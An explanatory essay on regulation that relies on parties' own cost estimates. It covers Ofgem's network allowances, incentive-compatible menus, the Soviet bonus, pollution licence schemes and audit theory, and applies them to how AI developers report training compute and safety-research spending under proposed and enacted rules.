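# Regulated Parties That Estimate Their Own Costs: Reliability, Verification and AI Developers

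## How a party's own estimate comes to set its allowance

Many regulatory regimes rely on figures that the regulated party produces about itself. A gas network forecasts the cost of running its pipes, a shipbuilder estimates the price of a warship, a factory reports its emissions, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) counts the computation used to train a model. Regulators then use this figure, called a self-supplied estimate, to set how much money the party may recover, how many emissions permits it receives, or which safety duties it must meet. The party usually knows the underlying quantity better than anyone else, but it also has a stake in the result.

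Northern Gas Networks, which distributes gas in the north of England, is an ordinary case. In December 2024 it sent Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, a business plan for the five years from April 2026 to March 2031. After some adjustments to the input data, its proposed spending was £1,853.0m. Ofgem allowed £1,656.7m, or 10.6% less, in its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025). This second figure is the company's allowance, the amount of money (in other regimes, of emissions or computation) that a party may recover, spend or use under a rule. Customers pay for it through their bills. The company's actual spending, called the outturn, will not be known until the period ends.

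The allowance matters because the company keeps a fraction of whatever it does not spend. This fraction, called the sharing rate, is also the share of any overspend that the company must bear. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, a summary by an economics consultancy, gives a rate of 50% for gas distribution. If Northern Gas Networks spends £1,600m, it underspends by £56.7m and keeps about £28m, leaving aside tax and the timing of payments. If Ofgem had instead granted the whole request and the company had spent £1,656.7m, it would have kept about £98m without making any saving.

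That second calculation is hypothetical. The 10.6% cut does not measure slack, which is the part of a requested budget that exceeds what the party expects to need. Ofgem gives several reasons for the gaps between requests and allowances. Sometimes it judged the work inefficiently costed or poorly justified. In other cases it agreed the spending was probably necessary but preferred to set the allowance later, when the scope would be clearer.

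### Why regulators ask

Ofgem tries to estimate what a notional company of average efficiency would need to spend. It could do this from past spending and comparisons between companies, but without the companies' plans it would miss much of what they know. Frontier Economics' *Output 2* (2014), a consultancy report on electricity distribution in New Zealand, names three things that a network company knows better than its regulator: its potential future costs, what happens to service quality if it delays spending, and where it could spend on running costs instead of investment. Using the company's own forecast also holds the company to it, because any overspend is then measured against a number the company chose.

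The New Zealand network companies commissioned that report, so its strong support for company forecasts is unsurprising. But Ofgem also gives weight to companies' evidence. It requires engineering papers that set out the need, options and cost of major projects, and it raised the total allowance for gas distribution by £2.0bn between its draft and final decisions, partly because companies had sent stronger evidence.

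Regulators usually compare the company's figure with their own estimate, called a benchmark. The benchmark is not always independent of the companies. Oxera's *Menu regulation* describes a proposal by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, to build part of its benchmark from the companies' first business plans. Oxera notes that companies might then inflate those plans, which would raise the benchmark.

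### Three uses and the direction of bias

A party's own cost estimate can set its allowance, determine whether a duty applies to it, or show that it spent a required amount. The party benefits from a different kind of error in each case.

Suppose a regulator sets a company's allowance at *A* = *wr* + (1 − *w*)*b*, where *r* is the company's request, *b* is the regulator's own benchmark and *w* is the weight on the request. The company privately expects to spend *c*, so its slack is *r* − *c*. If it keeps a share *s* of any underspend (the sharing rate), its expected gain is *s*(*A* − *c*). Each extra pound in the request therefore raises the expected gain by *s* × *w* pounds. With equal weights, an option that Frontier Economics considers, and a sharing rate of 50%, the increase is 25 pence. The increase is positive at any weight above zero, so overstating costs pays unless the scheme penalises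 it. The same reasoning applies to a contract price negotiated from the contractor's cost estimate, and to free emissions permits issued in proportion to reported past emissions.

Companies therefore also gain by understating anything that *lowers* an allowance. Ofgem cuts allowances each year by the productivity improvement it expects even from an efficient company. The highest rate any network company proposed was 0.7% a year. Ofgem treated this as a minimum, citing the companies' incentive to "aim down", and settled on 1%. Ofgem relied on this incentive and did not measure how far the companies had understated the rate.

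A threshold works differently, because a figure has the same effect wherever it falls above the line. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties, once its training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic steps used to train the model, counted under a stated rule about what to include. The incentive to understate is strongest just above the threshold. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can escape the presumption by understating its count by about 9%, while one at 10²⁶ would have to understate by 90%, and any smaller understatement would gain it nothing.

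The trigger can also be an amount of money. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover systems trained with computing that costs more than $100m at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would add a $500m revenue test for operators that offer the system to others.

A quota requires that some minimum share of a total go to an approved purpose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a research group, includes an example in which AI companies must devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research. A developer that uses 15 of its 100 units of compute this way can comply by doing more safety research. It can also relabel ten units of existing work as safety research without changing the work, or leave 40 units out of the reported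 total, since 15 is 25% of 60.

| Use of the estimate | Example | What the party gains by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sets an allowance | Northern Gas Networks' five-year spending plan | Higher expected costs |
| Decides whether a duty applies | Training compute under the EU AI Act | Lower compute, if the true figure is near the threshold |
| Shows that the party spent a required amount | A proposed 25% share of compute for safety research | More qualifying work, or a smaller total |

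A party may gain from overstating a quantity under one rule and understating it under another. A factory gains from reporting high emissions when they determine its free permits, and from reporting low emissions when it must surrender a permit for every tonne. The same could happen with AI research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from the AI developer Anthropic that would cover companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. A company near the spending threshold would want its research budget to look small, but if it had also promised to spend heavily on safety research, it would want that part of the budget to look large. A regulator that sees both filings can easily compare them.

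### Three sources of error

An estimate can be wrong without being dishonest. In 2011 New Zealand's electricity distributors, excluding one company, forecast $578m of network investment for 2012, but they spent $486m. The real gap is somewhat wider, because the forecast is in 2011 dollars and the spending is in 2012 dollars. Frontier Economics lists the possible explanations for such gaps: genuine savings, poor forecasting, changed conditions such as weaker demand, a change in service quality, and "gaming", in which a company persuades the regulator to accept a higher forecast than it expects to need. It concedes that a regulator can hardly tell which explanation accounts for most of a gap.

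Honest uncertainty about the future is the easiest source of error to study. The natural tool is an ex-post check, which is a comparison, audit or re-measurement made after the party has filed its estimate. Comparing one forecast with the actual result gives the size of the error. Comparing many shows whether the errors tend in one direction, because an unbiased method should be too high about as often as it is too low. Even a consistent tendency is weak evidence of gaming if all the companies faced the same fall in demand.

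Regulators can also reduce how much anyone has to forecast. Ofgem links some allowances to price indices, adjusts others for the volume of work when unit costs are stable, and reopens the decision when neither price nor quantity is predictable. It also ties some funding to named projects and can take the money back if the company does not deliver them. Without this check on delivery, Ofgem could not tell from an underspend whether the company had found a cheaper method or skipped the work.

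A second source of error is the party's choice among permitted definitions. Comparing the estimate with the actual cost can miss this error entirely, since the party may count both figures by the same generous rule. A regulator can reduce the error by writing a counting rule and recalculating every party's figure under it. Ofgem had to do this on a small scale when employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, went up. Two companies had included estimates of the increase in their business plans and others had not, so Ofgem removed those estimates from its assessment to make the plans comparable. The phrase "at US cloud prices" in the AI Kill Switch Act also sets a common rule. Without it, a developer that owns its chips could report a lower internal cost.

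Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute between "capabilities" work, which makes models more able, and everything else. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply, but they would include any project that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would also need to convert hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the conversion ratios.

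The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two. It proposes requiring companies to publish, by default, the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. Competitors could then use any capabilities advance hidden there, so companies would have less reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research, and auditors would have less to classify. The group acknowledges that companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant.

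The third source is falsehood, which means reporting something the party knows to be untrue. Past spending and completed training runs leave invoices, meter readings and computer logs, which an auditor can sample and re-measure. A forecast can't be checked this way. It is a lie if the party privately expects a different figure, and the eventual cost can't prove that. An internal budget with a lower figure could, and so could an employee who helped prepare the filing.

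The AI proposals draw on both kinds of evidence. Dean and Larsen want every workload logged with its user, chip type and hours, and a third-party auditor to verify the totals. They also want a published description of about 30 randomly chosen projects in the non-capabilities category. They list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to a company's leadership as remaining risks. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how much compute serves outside customers, if the government punishes cheating harshly. Neither scheme has yet been tested on a company with a reason to evade it.

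### Where AI developers stand

As of December 2026, reported training compute works mainly as a threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that the European Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026. The most significant of the July 2026 amendments postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, quoted after those amendments in a United Daily News report on the EU's AI rules (2026), still treated 10²⁵ FLOP as the line for systemic risk and expected hundreds of models to cross it within a few years.

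The comparable measures in the US Congress are still bills. The AI Kill Switch Act is in committee. A Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It had not had a hearing by early November, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece by Heffernan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision.

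Safety spending has a weaker status, as either a voluntary pledge or a proposed quota. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance. The accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The milestones reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from early December, cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but include no minimum for safety spending.

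Compute allowances have so far only been proposed. The AI Futures Project's example would reserve 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving an allowance of 5% for advancing capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. Under either plan, a developer would gain by overstating its total compute and understating the part it uses to make its models more capable. No company has yet had to report under such a rule, so evidence of how parties behave when their own figures set their allowances has to come from older regimes, such as those for energy networks and defence procurement.

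## Theory: when an honest estimate pays

If a regulator granted every request in full and checked nothing, every company would do best to ask for the largest sum the regulator would accept, whatever its real costs were. The requests would all be the same, so the regulator would learn nothing from them. The regulator could instead repay whatever a company spends, which amounts to a sharing rate of zero. The company would then gain nothing by inflating its request, but it would also gain nothing by spending less.

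Between these extremes, economists have designed rules under which a company earns most by reporting what it really expects. They assume that a company lies whenever lying is profitable, and experiments on budget requests have tested this assumption.

### The ratchet effect

A regulator that distrusts forecasts can set the allowance from past spending, but then a company that cuts its costs gets a lower allowance in the next period. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a company in the last year of a five-year period finds a way to save £10m a year, and the regulator will base the next allowance on this year's spending. If the company starts saving at once, it keeps £5m this year (at a 50% sharing rate), but its allowance is then £10m a year lower. If it waits until the new period begins, it gives up that £5m but keeps £5m a year for five years, or £25m before discounting.

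Managers in Soviet-type economies faced the same calculation. They earned a bonus for reaching a target and more for beating it, but their superiors based each new target partly on past output. Bain, Miller and colleagues call it the conventional wisdom that such managers produce less than they could (*The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*).

The ratchet also weakens ex-post checks. A regulator can infer from an underspend that the last forecast was too high, so a company that inflated its request has a reason to spend the surplus. If it does, its actual spending will match its forecast, and comparing the two will not reveal the inflation.

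### The Soviet bonus scheme

In 1971 Soviet planners introduced a bonus meant to make managers volunteer ambitious targets. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what it would lead a manager to report. The planners first propose a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise then chooses its own target, and its planned bonus rises by β for every unit by which this exceeds the tentative one. At the end of the year it receives α for each unit produced above its chosen target and loses γ for each unit of shortfall. In symbols, with *T*₀ the tentative target, *B*₀ its bonus, *T* the chosen target and *y* the output:

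- bonus = *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) + α(*y* − *T*) if output reaches the target
- bonus = *B*₀ + β(*T* − *T*₀) − γ(*T* − *y*) if it falls short

The scheme works only if α is smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ. Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, and a manager knows the factory will produce 1,000 units. If the manager sets a target of 990 instead of 1,000, the factory loses 3 in planned bonus and gets back only 2 for beating the target. A target of 1,010 adds 3 to the planned bonus, but the factory loses 6 for the shortfall. The manager therefore does best by naming 1,000.

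Few managers know their output in advance. A manager who is unsure can ask what happens if the target goes up by one unit. If output turns out high enough to meet it, the factory gains β and loses α, a net gain of β − α. If output falls short, the factory gains β and pays γ, a net loss of γ − β. Let *F* be the probability of a shortfall. Raising the target pays as long as (1 − *F*)(β − α) exceeds *F*(γ − β), and the manager stops where the two are equal:

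*F* = (β − α) / (γ − α)

With the numbers above, *F* = 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so the manager names the target that the factory has a 25% chance of missing. If output follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100, that target is about 933. The report is honest in the sense that it follows from the manager's beliefs and the published coefficients, but it gives the 25th percentile of the output the manager expects, not the average.

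The direction reverses for costs, because a cost overrun is equivalent to an output shortfall. The same coefficients would lead a company to forecast the cost it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If it expected costs of £1,000m on average, with a standard deviation of £100m, it would forecast about £1,067m. Across many honest companies, three in four forecasts would turn out too high. A regulator that expected honest forecasts to be too high only half the time would wrongly conclude that the companies were cheating.

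Planners can choose which quantile the manager reports by setting α, β and γ. If β is midway between α and γ, *F* is 50% and the manager reports the median. Weitzman recommends making β proportional to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortfall. A high γ leads managers to set cautious targets, which suits raw materials that other factories cannot run without. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had analysed the coefficients this way. Their rule required only that γ be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it.

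A risk-averse manager picks a lower target than the formula gives, while one who can make up a shortfall with extra work, at a personal cost of less than γ per unit, picks a higher one. If that cost is 0.4, it replaces γ in the formula and *F* becomes 50%. But output then never falls below the target, because the manager makes up any shortfall. When output exactly matches the plan, the reason may therefore be effort to hit the target as much as skill in forecasting.

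Weitzman left the ratchet out of his formal model. He thought that fixing the coefficients for five years would weaken the ratchet but not eliminate it.

### A menu for cost forecasts

British regulators have applied a similar idea to network companies. They offer a menu, which is a set of contracts from which the company chooses, in this case by filing its forecast. Let *x* be the forecast as a percentage of the regulator's benchmark, so that 120 means a forecast 20% above it, and let *c* be actual spending on the same scale. The following menu has the form that Ofgem used, with rounder numbers:

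- allowance = 75 + 0.25*x*
- sharing rate = 0.5 − 0.002(*x* − 100)
- side payment = −0.025(*x* − 100) − 0.0005(*x*² − 10,000)

The company's reward is the sharing rate times (allowance − *c*), plus the side payment, where all amounts of money are percentages of the benchmark. A higher forecast gives the company a larger allowance, but also a smaller share of any underspend and a lower side payment.

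To find the best forecast, add one point to *x* and sum the three effects. The larger allowance is worth 0.25 times the sharing rate. The lower sharing rate costs 0.002 times the gap between allowance and spending. The side payment falls by 0.025 + 0.001*x*. Since the sharing rate can also be written as 0.7 − 0.002*x*, the total is:

0.25(0.7 − 0.002*x*) − 0.002(75 + 0.25*x* − *c*) − 0.025 − 0.001*x* = 0.002(*c* − *x*)

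The result is positive while the forecast is below the true cost and negative once it is above, so the company does best at *x* = *c*. A forecast that is wrong by *d* points, in either direction, costs the company 0.001*d*². On a benchmark of £1,000m the menu gives these rewards:

| Forecast | Sharing rate | Allowance | Side payment | Reward if it spends £900m | £1,000m | £1,100m | £1,200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
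| £900m | 52% | £975m | +£12m | £51m | −£1m | −£53m | −£105m |
| £1,000m | 50% | £1,000m | £0m | £50m | £0m | −£50m | −£100m |
| £1,100m | 48% | £1,025m | −£13m | £47m | −£1m | −£49m | −£97m |
| £1,200m | 46% | £1,050m | −£27m | £42m | −£4m | −£50m | −£96m |

In each spending column, the highest reward is in the row with the matching forecast. A company that expects to spend £1,000m and forecasts £1,200m loses £4m. Whatever its forecast, a company still gains by spending less, because rewards fall from left to right along every row.

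The side payment makes an honest forecast the most profitable one. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK body that hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, illustrated this in *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015) with Ofgem's menu for electricity distributors. Without the side payment, a company that expected to spend exactly the benchmark of 100 would have gained most by forecasting 130, the highest figure in the illustration. With the side payment, it gained most by forecasting 100.

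Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), slides for an industry workshop, compares two versions of its menu for transmission networks. In one version, a quarter of the allowance comes from the company's forecast. In the other, the allowance always equals the benchmark. With suitable side payments, both give identical rewards in every cell. Giving weight to the forecast would, on its own, reward a company for inflating its forecast. The weight does no harm when the side payment cancels this effect, but it makes the scheme harder to follow.

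Unlike the Soviet bonus, this menu elicits an average. Once the company has chosen a forecast, its reward falls by the same amount for every extra pound it spends, so its expected reward depends only on the average cost it expects. Under the Soviet bonus, the penalty for missing the target by one unit exceeds the reward for beating it by one, and this asymmetry leads to a quantile. A regulator that later compares forecasts with actual costs needs to know which rule the companies faced. Risk aversion would still push the forecast upwards under the menu, because a higher forecast lowers the sharing rate, so the company bears less of any overrun.

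A menu can also be designed not to reward honesty. Under the scheme Ofwat developed for its 2019 review of water prices, a company that spent 90% of the benchmark would keep 6.0% of the benchmark if it had forecast 90%, but 6.5% if it had forecast 80%. Ofgem describes the scheme's purpose as encouraging ambition, whereas its own menu aimed for accuracy. Companies might still hesitate to file a very low forecast, since the regulator could use it to cut the benchmark.

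### What honesty costs the regulator

Misreporting carries a penalty because the sharing rate falls as forecasts rise, and the penalty is larger when the rate falls faster. In the example, the rate falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of forecast, and inflating the forecast by 20 points costs the company £4m. The same inflation on the same benchmark would cost £5m under Ofgem's transmission menu, where the rate falls by 2.5 points, and £10m under the electricity distribution menu, where it falls by 5. It would cost £20m under an "enhanced" version that Ofgem considered in 2018, where the rate falls by 10.

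Under the enhanced version, a company that forecast 130% of the benchmark would have kept only 20% of any underspend, so it would have had little reason to control its costs. A regulator that wants honest forecasts has to give some companies weak incentives to save.

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) develops a theory with this compromise at its centre. In its model, the regulator sees the final cost but can't tell how much of it reflects the company's circumstances and how much its effort. Oxera describes the simplest version, with two kinds of company and two contracts. Suppose one company could do a job for £92m and another only for £108m, and the regulator doesn't know which is which. It offers a choice between a fixed price of £100m and repayment of actual cost. The efficient company takes the fixed price and earns £8m. The other would lose £8m on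 the fixed price, so it takes repayment. The regulator learns each company's type from its choice, but it pays £8m for the information and accepts that the high-cost company will not try very hard.

With many types of company the menu needs many contracts, but each can be simple. Laffont and Tirole (1988) recall that the best rule for sharing overruns in their earlier one-period model was linear, meaning that the company bears a constant share of each extra pound. Evans (2010) explains the geometry. The company's payment, plotted against its cost, is a curve that falls and flattens as cost rises. The regulator can replace this curve with its tangents, straight lines that each touch it at one point, and let the company choose among them. In the menu above, the curve is the reward for an honest forecast and each row of the table is a tangent. A company that misreports chooses a line that touches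 the curve at the wrong cost. At the company's actual cost that line is below the curve, so its reward is smaller than if it had forecast honestly.

### When the forecast moves the benchmark

So far the benchmark has stayed at £1,000m whatever the company filed. Suppose instead that the inflated forecast of £1,200m raises the benchmark by 2%, to £1,020m. The company's forecast is now 117.6% of the benchmark and its true cost is 98.0%. This gives an allowance of 104.4%, a sharing rate of 46.5% and a side payment of −2.36%. The reward is 0.60% of £1,020m, or about £6m, whereas the same inflated forecast lost the company £4m when the benchmark was independent.

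If the benchmark were the average forecast of ten companies of equal size, one company could raise it by 2% by inflating its own forecast by 20%. With that much influence, a company would profit most by inflating by about 26 points, which would be worth £6.5m. If all ten inflated by 20%, the benchmark would be £1,200m and every company's forecast would match it. Each would spend £1,000m and pay no penalty, and would gain £100m by keeping half of the £200m difference.

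Steeper penalties reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The gain from a higher benchmark grows in proportion to the lie, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough lie is profitable whenever the company's forecast has any influence on the benchmark. In the example, inflating the forecast by 20 points breaks even once it raises the benchmark by about 0.8%.

Ofgem's benchmark for electricity distributors depended on the companies' filings. *British Gas Trading Limited* records that Ofgem said it compared the companies' submissions and set its view of efficient cost at the upper quartile, the level that the most efficient quarter achieve or beat. In a simple ranking, one company can shift a quartile less than an average, because a company whose estimate is already above the quartile does not move it by estimating higher. But a quartile gives no protection when every company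 inflates its estimate. The distributors argued that cutting their plans by £743m after a first round had reduced Ofgem's estimate of efficient spending by £625m, and offered this as evidence that the process served customers. If they were right about the cause, the benchmark also fell by 84p for every pound they cut from their plans.

A regulator can build a more independent benchmark from engineering estimates, audited past costs or the costs of companies outside the scheme. Where it has no such benchmark, it can reduce the company's share of any underspend or overspend. Ofgem considered doing this through a "blended" sharing rate. If a company had £600m of costs that the regulator could estimate for itself, with a 50% sharing rate, and £400m that it could not, with a rate of zero, the overall rate would be 30%. The company would gain less from slack in the costs that only it could estimate,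 but also less from real savings in those costs.

### Truthful reports from polluters

Evan Kwerel proposed a scheme in 1977 that uses firms' reports without any benchmark. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) describes it. Firms tell the regulator what it would cost them to cut pollution. The regulator uses these reports to calculate how many tradable licences to pollute it will issue, a fixed number, and what subsidy it will promise for every licence a firm holds in excess of its emissions.

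An example shows why a lie backfires. Suppose that when total emissions are *E* tonnes, one more tonne does £*E* of damage and cutting one more tonne costs firms £(100 − *E*). The best total is 50 tonnes, where the damage and the cost of cutting are both £50 per tonne. If firms report honestly, the regulator issues 50 licences with a subsidy of £50, and the licence price is £50.

Now suppose firms exaggerate the cost of each cut by £20, hoping for more licences. The regulator issues 60 licences and sets the subsidy at £60. No firm will sell a licence for less than the subsidy, so the price is £60. If firms instead understate their costs by £20, the regulator issues only 40 licences, and competition for them also drives the price to £60. Either way, the firms' total bill for licences and clean-up, after subsidies, rises from £3,750 to £4,200.

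Dasgupta and colleagues list several limits. The scheme needs a competitive market with many firms, and a tonne from one firm must do the same damage as a tonne from another. Honesty is a firm's best policy only if it expects the others to be honest. If the others exaggerate, a firm can bring the price back down by understating. The example also assumes that firms buy their licences, since a firm given more free licences than it needed would want a high price. Montero (2006), in *Simple Auction Mechanism for Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, finds important limitations no matter how the regulator distributes the licences.

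Dasgupta and colleagues offer an alternative in which each firm does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other firms do. Each firm pays a tax equal to the total pollution damage plus the other firms' reported clean-up costs, adjusted by an amount that its own report cannot affect. Apart from that adjustment, the firm's tax and its own clean-up costs add up to the total cost to society, so the firm gains by giving the regulator the information needed to minimise that total. The tax does not balance the government's budget, and the model assumes that the regulator can observe every firm's emissions at no cost.

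### Audits and penalties

The Soviet bonus and the cost menu also depend on an accurate measure of actual results. If a company can misstate those results, or move spending into a category outside the scheme, the rewards for honest forecasting lose their effect, so someone has to pay for the records to be checked.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models an agreement between two people, one of whom privately learns how much a project has earned. The other can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the amount earned, because the informed person would always claim whatever result required the smallest payment. The best simple contract therefore sets a fixed payment and calls for an audit only when the informed person claims to have earned too little to make it. A loan with bankruptcy works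 this way, as does an insurance policy that doesn't cover small losses. By the same logic, a regulator could grant companies a standard allowance and investigate only those that ask for more.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. If a guaranteed audit is more than enough to deter a false claim, the auditor can save money by skipping some audits and still deter it.

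A short calculation gives the necessary penalty. Suppose a company gains *G* by cheating and the regulator catches it with probability *p*. If caught, it repays the gain and pays a fine. Cheating doesn't pay when *p* × (repayment + fine) is at least *G*, so:

repayment + fine ≥ *G* / *p*

If a cheat gains £10m and has a 10% chance of being caught, the total penalty must be at least £100m, which means repaying the £10m and paying a £90m fine. Repayment alone leaves the cheat with an expected profit of £9m. In principle, a regulator could audit very rarely and impose enormous fines. Townsend found that the probability of an audit can approach zero if punishment has no limit, though nothing would deter cheating if the regulator never audited.

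Punishments have limits in practice. If the law caps the fine at £30m, the total is £40m and the regulator must catch at least one cheat in four. Bankruptcy also limits the punishment when a company can't pay the full amount.

Townsend's audits make no mistakes. Suppose instead that the regulator audits 10% of companies, and an audit flags 80% of cheats but also 10% of honest companies. A cheat then has an 8% chance of being punished, and an honest company has a 1% chance. Cheating raises the risk by only seven percentage points, so the total penalty must be £143m to deter cheating. An honest company would expect to lose about £1.4m from false accusations. Very large fines are hard to defend when definitions are vague, because an auditor and an honest company may classify the same cost differently. They are even harder to defend for forecasts, because a company can overrun or underspend through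 luck.

An auditor may also collude with the company. One that discovers the £10m fraud could save the company £100m by keeping quiet, so a larger penalty makes a larger bribe worthwhile. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may keep quiet without a bribe, in the hope of being hired again. Townsend's model has no third-party auditors, so it doesn't show how to prevent this. A regulator could have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work and could punish the first for what it missed, but the second auditor would need to have no stake in the result.

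### Commitment, repetition and complexity

Each of these schemes relies on the regulator to keep its word after it has seen the reports. In the two-contract example, the efficient company earned £8m by revealing that it could do the job for £92m. When the contract comes up for renewal, the regulator will be tempted to offer only £92m. A company that foresees this may choose repayment of actual cost the first time and let its spending rise to £108m, at customers' expense, so that it looks like the high-cost type. It gives up the £8m profit now so that it can still earn it after renewal.

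Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their theory to repeated dealings because relationships between regulators and firms often last many periods. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) adds that firms in such relationships may invest too little in cutting costs if they expect the regulator to reopen the agreement and pass the savings on to customers. A long contract helps only if the firm believes that the regulator will not reopen it.

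Ofgem's experience with electricity distributors shows how hard it can be for a regulator to commit to its terms. Ofgem had announced that a company whose forecast matched the benchmark would earn its normal return and no bonus. After the companies had filed their plans, it cut its estimates of efficient cost so far that none of the companies still subject to the menu would have earned a reward. It then raised the break-even forecast from 100 to 102.9, which cost customers about £290m. British Gas, which sells energy over these networks, appealed. It argued in *British Gas Trading Limited* that the change could not improve plans already filed and that companies would now expect softer penalties. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to forecast well in future if it changed the standard after they had filed and eliminated their rewards. The conflict arose because Ofgem worked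 out part of its benchmark after seeing the plans.

Complexity is a more ordinary obstacle, because a company that doesn't understand a menu can't respond to it as the theory predicts. Weitzman mentions reports that some Soviet enterprises had trouble understanding the new bonus, and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed. Evans observes that procurement agencies don't typically use complex contracts. Montero makes a similar point about alternatives to Kwerel's pollution scheme that use non-linear or firm-specific payments.

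The reward for honesty may also be too small to notice. In one of Ofgem's worked examples for its gas distribution menu, a company that forecasts £105m and spends £85m earns £12.1m, compared with £12.4m if its forecast had been accurate. By 2018 Ofgem had found that companies were forecasting more than they expected to spend, and it was considering whether to strengthen and simplify the menu or replace it. The strengthened version would have raised the difference in this example from £0.3m to £2m. But it would also have severely penalised a company whose forecast differed only slightly from Ofgem's, even if Ofgem's was the wrong one.

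## Experiments on budget requests and audits

Researchers have tested whether people lie whenever they would gain from it by giving laboratory participants a cost that nobody else can see and recording how large a budget they request. They have also run trials that changed the audits faced by industrial plants in India, villages in Indonesia and taxpayers in Denmark. In each trial, the researchers chose at random who would face the changed audits. Regulators usually audit the parties they already suspect, so without random assignment, a comparison of audited and unaudited parties would confuse the effect of an audit with the reason for it.

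### Budget requests in the laboratory

*Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, 2001) set the pattern for later laboratory experiments. A participant plays a manager who knows what a project will cost and asks the firm for a budget. The firm pays the amount requested without checking it, and the manager keeps whatever the project doesn't use.

Suppose the cost can be anything from £400 to £600, and the manager learns that it is £450. The highest request the firm could believe is £600, so the available slack is £150. A manager who asks for £450 takes none of it, one who asks for £600 takes all of it, and one who asks for £510 takes 40%.

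With no audit, no penalty and no later round in which a bad reputation could hurt, managers who cared only about money would all ask for £600, and those who refused to lie would ask for £450. In this and many later experiments, managers often took only part of the slack, which is harder to explain than either extreme. A manager who asks for £510 has lied, but has also given up £90 that nobody could have stopped them from taking. Perhaps people dislike large lies more than small ones, or perhaps they want to look honest while still making some money.

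When managers are partly honest, even an inflated request carries information about the true cost. If every manager took 40% of the available slack, a cost of *c* would produce a request of 240 + 0.6*c*, and a regulator that knew this could infer from a request of £510 that the project cost £450. In practice some managers take all the slack and others take none, so a regulator that corrects for average inflation penalises the honest ones. An honest manager whose project costs £510 would receive only £450.

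In *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006) treat the manager's decision as a trade-off between appearing honest and profiting from a false report. An information system gives the firm some independent evidence about the cost, which helps it judge whether the manager is lying. Such a system can make reports more honest even when the firm still pays every request.

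The precision of the system affects both sides of this trade-off. In the example above, a coarse system might show the firm only that the cost is below £500. The manager could then ask for £500 and still look honest, taking £50 of slack and giving up £100. A precise system might show that the cost is between £440 and £460. To look honest, the manager would then have to ask for no more than £460 and give up at least £140. Precision therefore leaves less room for a hidden lie, but it also means the manager must give up more money to look honest, and a manager who is unwilling to do so may ask for the full £600. This second effect matters much less for a regulator that can refuse a request its evidence contradicts.

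Monitoring can also weaken other motives for restraint. *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty* (2016) reports that an information system made managers less honest when their report decided whether the firm made a profit or a loss, and more honest otherwise. A plausible explanation is that managers had limited their dishonesty to spare the firm a loss, but felt less responsible for its results once it was checking on them.

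The Soviet bonus and the cost menu are meant to make honesty profitable, so that it doesn't depend on motives like these. *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation* describes an experiment on a related idea, in which superiors used a subordinate's budget both to allocate resources and to judge performance. These uses can create opposing incentives, because a modest target is easier to beat but an ambitious one can justify more resources. Combining them eliminated slack and increased effort and performance. When superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources, showing co-workers each subordinate's budget and results also reduced slack.

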